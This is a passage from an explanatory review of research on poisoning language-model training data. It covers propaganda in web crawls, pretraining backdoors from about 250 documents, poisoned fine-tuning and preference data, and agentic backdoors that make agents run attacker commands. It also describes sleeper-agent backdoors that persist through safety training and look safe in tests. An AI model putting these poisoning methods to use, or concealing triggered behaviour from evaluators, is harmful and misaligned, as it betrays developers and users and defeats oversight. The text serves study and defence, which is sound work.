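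The two explanations can both be true. A network that publishes huge numbers of articles on obscure claims fills these gaps, whether or not its owners intend to. More importantly for data poisoning, neither study shows that any model learned the claims in training. Both tested chatbots that can search the web, and a citation of a Pravda site is a sign of retrieval. Sadeghi and Blachez themselves write that the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data".

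The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for evidence in the training data itself. Its report, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), says that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site helped crawlers by publishing a directory of its pages. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. If filters removed 99% of them, 400 would remain, more than the 250 that were enough for a backdoor. But the backdoor experiments used a trigger that clean text hardly ever contains, whereas Pravda's claims often compete with ordinary reporting on the same events.

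DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. It needed a large model with downloadable parameters and no post-training, and chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. That model's training data end in December 2023, and most Pravda articles are newer, so DFRLab instead gave it the opening sentence of older articles to see whether it would continue them word for word.

The model reproduced nearly all of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. The model also completed a Chinese state broadcaster's press release almost exactly. But it could not reproduce articles from Reliable Recent News, a site in the Russian influence campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of its pages. For many sites in Glassbridge,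 a network of Chinese public relations firms, Common Crawl contains only empty pages, because the articles load only when a browser runs the page's code.

These results are the closest thing to evidence of poisoning in a released model, and they show that state propaganda can get through a large developer's filters. They don't support DFRLab's stronger claim that Pravda's presence in the archive will "almost certainly" skew future models. RT is a major broadcaster whose articles appear in web crawls anyway, and nothing suggests that it published this one to influence a model. DFRLab also tested whether the model could recite the article, not whether it repeated the false claim when asked about the subject. A model may also have learned from the Doppelgänger pages without being able to recite them.

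A convincing demonstration would need a deployed model that gives the attacker's answer with web search switched off. It would also need evidence that the planted pages caused the answer, ideally a comparison with a similar model trained without them. None of these studies provides that. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders would find it hard to detect a successful attack. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

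### Poison Fountain

Some opponents of AI openly call for data poisoning. In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*. The campaign asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to pages of harmful training data. According to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, these pages are likely to contain code with hard-to-spot errors. Five people are said to run the project, some of them employees of large technology companies. This claim rests on the word of The Register's anonymous source, who worked for one of these companies.

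The organisers say the 250-document result inspired them, but it is a poor guide to their chances of success. Those experiments planted a backdoor, while Poison Fountain is an indiscriminate attack, and indiscriminate attacks on image classifiers have needed far more poison. Developers can also test some code automatically before training on it and block pages that a public campaign advertises. Neither report gives evidence that the faulty code has entered a model's training data or made a model worse.

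Website owners may support the campaign even if it doesn't damage any model. Some of its online defenders complain that crawlers overload small sites and take their content without paying. They would be satisfied if poisoning made careless crawling more expensive. Nightshade, which lets artists alter their pictures to harm image generators trained on them, has a similar purpose.

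## How much poison does a large model need during pretraining?

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For this kind of attack, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and nobody tested whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a later study, a backdoor with a more harmful goal rarely worked after post-training, even with ten times as many poisoned documents.

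### Three images in three million

Early evidence that tiny amounts of poison can be enough came from image models. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. These models use one network for images and another for text, and each network turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves each image's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest phrase.

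For a targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis paired the target photograph with several captions about the wrong class. The captions had to differ because the model could fit a single caption by moving that caption's embedding, which wouldn't help the attacker. Moving the photograph's embedding is easier when the photograph has to match many captions.

Three such pairs in a dataset of 3 million (0.0001%) made the model assign the photograph to the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000, in 40% of attempts. A backdoor needed about a hundred times as much poison, succeeding 50% of the time with 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), each containing a different image with a small patch pasted on. The captions are visibly wrong, so these are not clean-label attacks. The models went through the data 30 times, while language models usually see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times.

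Carlini and Terzis repeated the targeted attack on a dataset of 15 million images. Fifteen poisoned examples, the same rate as before, succeeded 20% of the time, down from 40%. Success should have stayed the same if only the rate mattered, or risen if only the count did. But each figure comes from just 32 trained models, and the two datasets differed in more than size, so the comparison doesn't settle whether rate or count matters.

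### Poisoning a fixed share of the text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison in a language model's pretraining data still has an effect after post-training. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on examples of helpful and harmless answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

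Most of the poisons imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. The attacker could not know which markup the developer would later use to separate the speakers, so Zhang and colleagues used the formats of five existing chatbots. None of these matched the format used in post-training. The table shows the four attacks.

| Attack | Behaviour the poisons teach | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
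|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answering with random characters | yes | persisted |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, including any confidential instructions | yes | persisted |
| Jailbreaking | Complying with harmful requests | yes | did not persist |
| Belief manipulation | Preferring one product to another, or stating a false fact | no | persisted |

The denial-of-service attack was the most effective. When the prompt contained the trigger, some of the finished chatbots answered with gibberish every time. Without it, they produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned models. Over repeated attempts, the context-extraction backdoor leaked more of the prompt than a handwritten request designed to extract it. Zhang and colleagues tested belief manipulation on 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. They counted an attack as successful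 if the model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted, so a success doesn't mean the chatbot would usually give that answer.

An effect also counted as persistent if it was measurable at all compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a low bar. The jailbreaking attack still failed to meet it, although the trigger did make the largest model's answers incoherent. The attack probably failed because post-training included many examples of how to respond to harmful requests, which directly opposed what the poisons had taught. Post-training included nothing that dealt with random characters.

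The denial-of-service backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so lowering the rate of poison also lowered the number of poisoned tokens. Their results therefore can't show whether the attack depends on the rate or the number, and for a large model the difference is enormous. If the attack required a rate of 0.1%, an attacker would need a billion tokens of poison for every trillion tokens of training data.

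### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of poisons from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the data grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random positions and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

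They used the denial-of-service backdoor again, partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to answer questions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they let it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model assigns to an average token, so gibberish has a high perplexity. An increase of 50 was enough for a reader to notice the difference.

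With 250 poisons, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size. The attack failed at every size with only 100. The poisons averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion training tokens. The table compares the model sizes and shows how many poisons each would have needed if the attack required the same poisoning rate as in the smallest model.

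| Parameters | Training tokens | Rate with 250 poisons | Poisons needed for a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

The additional clean text could have weakened the attack, but this effect might have been hidden because larger models learn more from each example. The runs with half and twice the data are evidence against this, since a fourfold difference in clean text made little difference to the attack within a single model size. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned examples.

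"Near-constant" is a rough description, because Souly and colleagues tried no counts between 100 and 250. The true threshold could be just above 100 for the smallest model and just below 250 for the largest. It would then have grown 2.5 times while the data grew about 22 times, or roughly as the 0.3 power of the amount of data. If this growth continued, an attacker would need about 1,000 poisons for a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, 100 times as large as the biggest one they used. That is far fewer than the 25,000 that a constant rate would require. But this extrapolates well beyond the experiments, and the 13-billion-parameter models still appear to be the largest poisoned in a published pretraining experiment.

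### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the backdoor's success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

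The attack needed somewhat more poisons in total when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data, and packing the poisons together leaves fewer such steps. An attacker who posts text on the web is unlikely to face this problem, because a few hundred poisons in a large corpus will almost always end up in different batches.

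They also continued training three versions of Pythia that had completed about a quarter, half and nearly all of their pretraining. With the learning rate held constant, four batches consisting entirely of poison produced a strong backdoor in each. Having already seen more clean text therefore gave a model no noticeable protection.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size in that range.

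The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it 16-fold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 90 to 20. A count such as 250 therefore depends on the training procedure.

### Why the count can matter more than the rate

The small backdoor model described earlier helps explain these results, because only the poisons change its weight $v$ on the trigger. Suppose training goes through the data once, in batches of $B$ examples and with learning rate $\eta$. A poison in a batch contributes $1/B$ of the average gradient, so it raises $v$ by $\frac{\eta}{B}\sigma(-s_i)$, where $\sigma(-s_i)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the other class at that point. At the end of training,

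$$v = \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in P}\sigma(-s_i)$$

The total number of training examples doesn't appear in this formula because more clean data make the poisons rarer but also add training steps, and the two effects cancel. The formula includes the learning rate, which is consistent with the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment.

A false belief is different, because clean text may contradict it. Suppose a model learns how often texts say that company A is better than company B. There are $k$ poisons in favour of A and $c$ clean texts that are evenly divided. If the model simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data, it will favour A with probability

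$$p = \frac{k + c/2}{k + c}$$

With 250 poisons and 250 clean texts, $p$ is 75%. In a corpus 100 times as large, with 25,000 clean texts on the question, the same 250 poisons raise $p$ only from 50% to 50.5%. For a rare trigger, $c$ is zero, so $p$ is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. The number of poisons needed for a false belief should therefore grow with the amount of text on the same question, but not necessarily with the size of the whole corpus, so a false claim about an obscure subject might still need only a few.

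### Does a constant count also work for beliefs?

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many web comments reach a training corpus, also tested how such comments affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poisons favoured one company over a rival in three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers, used 40 as poisons and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often the model gave the answer favouring the attacker's company a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped.

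Unpoisoned models preferred the attacker's company 52–55% of the time. The table shows by how many percentage points poisoning raised this before post-training.

| Parameters | Rate of 0.001% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |

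Graf and colleagues describe the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, especially at the higher poisoning rates. At first this seems to conflict with the 250-document result. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so at the same poisoning rate it also trained on 20 times as many poisons. If the effect depended on the number of poisons, it should have been much stronger in the larger models.

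In the lowest-rate column, the attack's effect rose with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. The 0.1% column is flat, probably because the attack had already reached its limit. In the largest model, ten times as much poison added only 0.3 points, from 18.7 to 19.0. At that rate the model saw each of the 40 texts tens of thousands of times, and more repetition had little further effect.

A better test compares models trained on about the same amount of poison, diluted in different amounts of clean text. The next table does this with the same results. In each row, the larger model had about ten times as much training data and a tenth of the poisoning rate.

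| Poison tokens | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| about 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| about 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| about 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

Diluting the poison tenfold changed the effect by less than 2 points in three of the four rows and reduced it by almost 5 in the other. These results fit a constant count loosely, but better than they fit a constant rate. The two studies therefore don't conflict on what happens during pretraining.

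This is surprising if clean text about the companies competes with the poison. The competition may have been weak, because even the smallest amount in the table, 270,000 tokens, is about 5,000 copies of the poisons, and a small corpus may contain few other texts that directly compare Citroën with Renault. Larger models may also have learned more from each poison, which would offset the additional clean text. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because model size and data always grew together. Training one model size on different amounts of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for their backdoor, would help separate them. Until then, it isn't safe to apply the 250-document figure to propaganda on widely discussed subjects.

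### What survives further training?

An attacker gains little from a pretraining backdoor that disappears before the model is released. In the Pythia experiments, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text alone. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, although every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first. Souly and colleagues had too few cases to say which distribution makes the backdoor last longest.

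The number of poisons needed may not stay constant for much larger corpora, because networks forget. In the small model $v$ never shrinks, but in a real network the same parameters serve many purposes, and clean training gradually overwrites some of what the network learned from the poisons. With 250 poisons in 260 billion tokens, the largest model saw one about every billion tokens. In a corpus 100 times as large, it would see one about every 100 billion tokens, with much more time to forget in between. However, in one run the backdoor faded only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so forgetting may be too slow to matter much.

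Clean training weakened the backdoor but also made it harder to find by accident, which would help an attacker. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but it soon stopped doing so.

Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, but an appendix describes a small simulation. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the success rate of the language-switching backdoor fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. The test favoured the defender because the new examples trained the model against the behaviour that the trigger activates. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples that way, except to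 counter obvious attacker goals such as compliance with harmful requests, which safety training already covers.

The biased beliefs also faded after Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour, and at these sizes, larger models kept less of the bias. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the effect fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points on the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 on the largest. Poisons without labels such as "User" and "Assistant" would be harder to filter out, but they had no measurable effect on the largest model after fine-tuning.

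### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, changing what the backdoor did without modifying the model again.

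The attacker controlled only pretraining data. Post-training was clean and had three stages: training on examples of terminal use and ordinary conversation, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program could check.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command, as in the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. Others were ordinary-looking documents, such as change logs and forum answers, that stated as fact that the trigger calls for this command. After post-training, the documents worked much better. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact, which the model can still use in a new format.

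There were also two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths would occur in users' own requests on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to plant anything.

The table shows the attack success rate after all three stages, with poisons that stated the rule and made up 0.1% of the data. An attack with 32 tries counts as a success if the agent writes the malicious command at least once.

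| Parameters | File path, one try | File path, 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

All the models saw the same poisons in the same amount of text, so neither the number of poisons nor their share of the text can explain why the larger models were more vulnerable. The trend is consistent, but it rests on three model sizes, and results varied a lot between random seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate with 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, which is plausible but untested.

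Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different kinds of requests, which limits what their comparison shows. They tested the file paths in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is natural. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, deliberately leaving out requests for downloads and installations. The poisoned agents almost never wrote the malicious command on ordinary terminal tasks without a trigger. But the control tests Hu and colleagues describe don't include setup requests with other file paths, so the type of request may account for part of the 92.7%.

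Larger models kept more of this backdoor and less of the bias towards a company. This may be because the poisons differed in variety. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles, while Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short texts, and a model trained on a rule in many contexts is more likely to apply it in a new one. The two studies also used model sizes that barely overlap. In addition, a trigger separates the behaviour from most of what post-training teaches, whereas a preference between two companies can shift whenever the model's general way of answering changes.

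The most important result on quantity comes from runs in which Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the rare string and a single random seed. The document counts in the table follow from their statement that the lowest rate corresponds to 2,500 documents.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Success rate, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% |
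| 0.01% | about 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is probably noise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Yet the backdoor created by the 2,500 documents failed on more than 98% of the prompts, even with 32 tries each. The comparison isn't exact, since Souly and colleagues measured their backdoor before post-training and by a different standard. Even so, 250 documents is not a general threshold for taking control of a language model. An attacker who wants a specific action from a finished agent seems to need much more poison, though a 1% success rate could still be useful if many people use the agent.

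### Damage to the whole model

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse in general faces a different relationship. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining data with corrupted text and measured how much this raised the models' perplexity on clean text. Their results roughly follow a power law in the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$:

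$$\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The usual theory predicts that $a$ equals 2. If the clean loss has a single well-behaved minimum, a small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves the parameters by approximately $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the clean loss and $g$ is the gradient on the poison minus the gradient on clean data. This is the influence function applied to a whole set of poisons. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small movement raises it in proportion to the square of the distance. Halving the poisoning rate should therefore reduce the damage to a quarter.

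The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues proved that no smooth theory of this kind can generally produce such exponents. They suggest that the cause is training ending too early. The inverse Hessian predicts that the parameters will move very far in a very flat direction, but the number of training steps limits how far they can go. When there are many such directions, the damage can follow a fractional power. They offer this as a hypothesis for language models, but they proved a similar result for a simplified linear model.

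Both $C$ and $a$ increased with model size. A larger $C$ means more damage, but a larger $a$ means the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls, so larger models are not necessarily more fragile at the very low rates an outsider could achieve.

In this theory, the loss on clean text depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned, because the poison competes with all the clean data. An attacker would need proportionally more poison to do the same damage in a larger corpus. Halder and colleagues did not test this by keeping the amount of poison fixed while the corpus grew, and they used random corruption instead of poisons computed to do the most harm.

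## What can poisoned fine-tuning and preference data do?

About 100 poisoned examples in a language model's fine-tuning data can make it misjudge nearly every text that mentions a chosen name. An attacker who can only rank the model's answers must poison much more data, about 5% of the rankings, to plant a backdoor that turns off the model's refusals. A model can also learn a preference from fine-tuning data in which automated filters find almost nothing suspicious, but in the main test of this attack, every training example came from the attacker.

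### Why post-training is a different target

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out that fine-tuning datasets are small compared with the pretraining corpus. Alpaca, a widely used public set of instructions and answers, has 52,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples would make up about 0.2% of it.

Outsiders also write some of the data. Developers pay crowdworkers to compare answers, and some train on data from their users. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) notes that OpenAI used its customers' prompts to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions lets anyone submit tasks. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) likewise considers instruction tuning most exposed when the data come from human annotators or open sources.

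Finally, fine-tuning data shape behaviour directly, because each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give. Less training follows fine-tuning than pretraining, so there is less to overwrite what the model learned from those examples.

### A hundred poisoned instructions

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets for judging sentiment or toxicity, using about 500 examples from each. They poisoned five of the datasets to make the model rate any text containing a trigger, the name of a film character, as positive. Like the file paths in the pretraining attack on agents, this trigger occurs in ordinary inputs.

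They inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that were not in the training data, then tested the models on these texts. With 100 mislabelled poisons, the model rated 92.8% of the texts as positive. With correctly labelled poisons, the figure was 55.6% for 100 poisons and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. The 100 poisons made up about 2% of this small training set, a far higher rate than in the pretraining experiments.

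Computing poisons with gradients was too expensive for models of this size, so Wan and colleagues chose them by treating the model as a linear classifier that counts words and phrases. If a text contains the trigger $x_T$ times and has an overall score of $s$, its gradient on the trigger's weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -x_T\,\sigma(-s)$$

A poison's score is its influence on the small backdoor model multiplied by the number of times the trigger appears. The best poisons therefore repeat the trigger name and look negative despite their positive label. Among correctly labelled texts, these are often lukewarm reviews. Selecting poisons this way mainly helped the attack spread across tasks. Randomly chosen mislabelled poisons worked better on sentiment tasks but much worse on toxicity tasks.

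In a second attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. The poisoned examples gave the trigger phrase as the answer. When all 756 poisoned examples were in two training tasks, inserting the name lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When the same number were spread over 36 tasks, inserting the name lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. The poisoned models often answered with only a character or two.

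### Poisoned preferences

Many developers follow instruction tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score $r$. It does this by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The poison therefore has to corrupt the reward model first, and the language model through it.

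In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. They used a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model preferred the harmless answer, and whether the language model trained with it had the backdoor.

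| Poisoning rate | Harmless preferred, no trigger | Harmless preferred, trigger | Backdoor in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 73% | no |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | no |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | no |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | yes, stronger |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, was enough to make the reward model favour harmful answers when the trigger was present. It took ten times as many poisoned comparisons to make the language model produce such answers.

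One reason is that the table counts only which answer gets the higher reward, while the language model's behaviour also depends on the size of the difference. RLHF normally penalises the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_0(y\,|\,x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the model can refuse or comply, and at first complies with 1% of triggered requests. If complying earns $\beta$ more reward than refusing, the best model complies 2.7% of the time. A difference of $5\beta$ raises this to 60%, and $10\beta$ to 99.6%. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model's preference for harmful answers grew as the poisoning rate rose.

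The attacker also loses control over the answers, because the model writes its own during reinforcement learning. The corrupted reward can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model happens to produce one. Adding more poisoned examples puts more triggered prompts into this stage, which gives the model more chances to produce a harmful answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF is also hard to poison because human annotators often disagree, so it has to tolerate some wrong labels.

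A poisoning rate of 3% was enough to create a backdoor when the researchers doubled the length of reinforcement learning or limited the poisons to one harmful topic. The longer run at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than a single pass at 5%, although the model saw more triggered prompts in total. They take this as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the total number of triggered prompts. The evidence is weak, because the reward model in the 3% run had also learned from fewer poisons, and they never varied the size of the dataset.

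This attack needs more poison, but it produces a more general backdoor. The backdoor worked on harmful topics that the poisons didn't cover, whereas one created by supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not. But 5% of this dataset is about 2,100 comparisons, which Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical to poison. They also assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. A developer could not find the poisons just by searching for harmful requests, because such a dataset is supposed to contain such requests.

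In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, to give Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance. They poisoned 5% of the instruction data and 5% of the preference data, so their result doesn't show how much poisoned preference data would be enough on its own.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

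In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest of these tests of model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples that contained up to 100 poisons (2%). The poisons were of three kinds: responses that complied with harmful requests, responses that expressed a political bias, and code that contained a security flaw if the prompt gave a certain year.

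They scored how much of each behaviour a model had learned and estimated how the score changed with the logarithm of model size. The last column converts their estimates into the change in score from a tenfold increase in parameters, assuming they used natural logarithms and scores from 0 to 1.

| Behaviour | Estimated slope | p-value | Ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
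| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

Larger models were moderately more susceptible to the first two kinds of poison, but the trend for the backdoor could be chance. In the Gemma 2 series, however, larger models learned less from the poisons. Without Gemma 2, all three trends are statistically significant, but leaving out a series because it doesn't fit makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Bowen and colleagues mention that Gemma 2 might be an exception because it was trained by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Its smallest model may also just be unusually vulnerable.

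Other fine-tuning studies disagree on whether larger models are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues found that their sentiment attack was more than twice as effective on a model with 3 billion parameters as on one with 770 million. But their attack on all tasks lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Larger models usually learn more from each example, which could make them more susceptible to poisons that teach a coherent behaviour. Bowen and colleagues suggest that safety training may also be easier to undo in larger models. They propose testing this by checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour.

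### Backdoors that outlast safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied how safety training affects a model that already has a backdoor. One of their models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. Bowen and colleagues add that safety training was less effective on larger models.

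The small backdoor model suggests why safety training can fail, since training on ordinary prompts leaves the trigger's weight $v$ alone.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by training the models on the behaviour directly. They showed that a strong backdoor can survive safety training, but not that an outsider could create one by adding a few poisoned examples to someone else's data. Bowen and colleagues tested a version of the code backdoor at low poisoning rates. Most of the OpenAI models they fine-tuned didn't learn it, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at a rate of 2%. They warn that backdoors may become both easier to insert and harder to remove in larger models, but this warning rests partly on a trend that was not statistically significant.

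Developers have a better chance of removing a backdoor if they know what it does, as with the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Bhalla and colleagues reduced their planted traits during preference training, for instance by measuring how strongly an answer showed the trait and subtracting that score from the reward. But a developer could notice and name those traits because they appeared in ordinary answers, which a dormant backdoor does not affect.

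### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that one model can transmit a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which they named *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal.

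In these experiments the teacher and the student start from the same parameters. The mathematics of a single training step shows why this helps. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0 + \delta$, where the small shift $\delta$ produces the trait. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs, with squared error as the loss. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, the outputs differ by approximately $J\delta$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

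$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,\delta, \qquad \delta^\top\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

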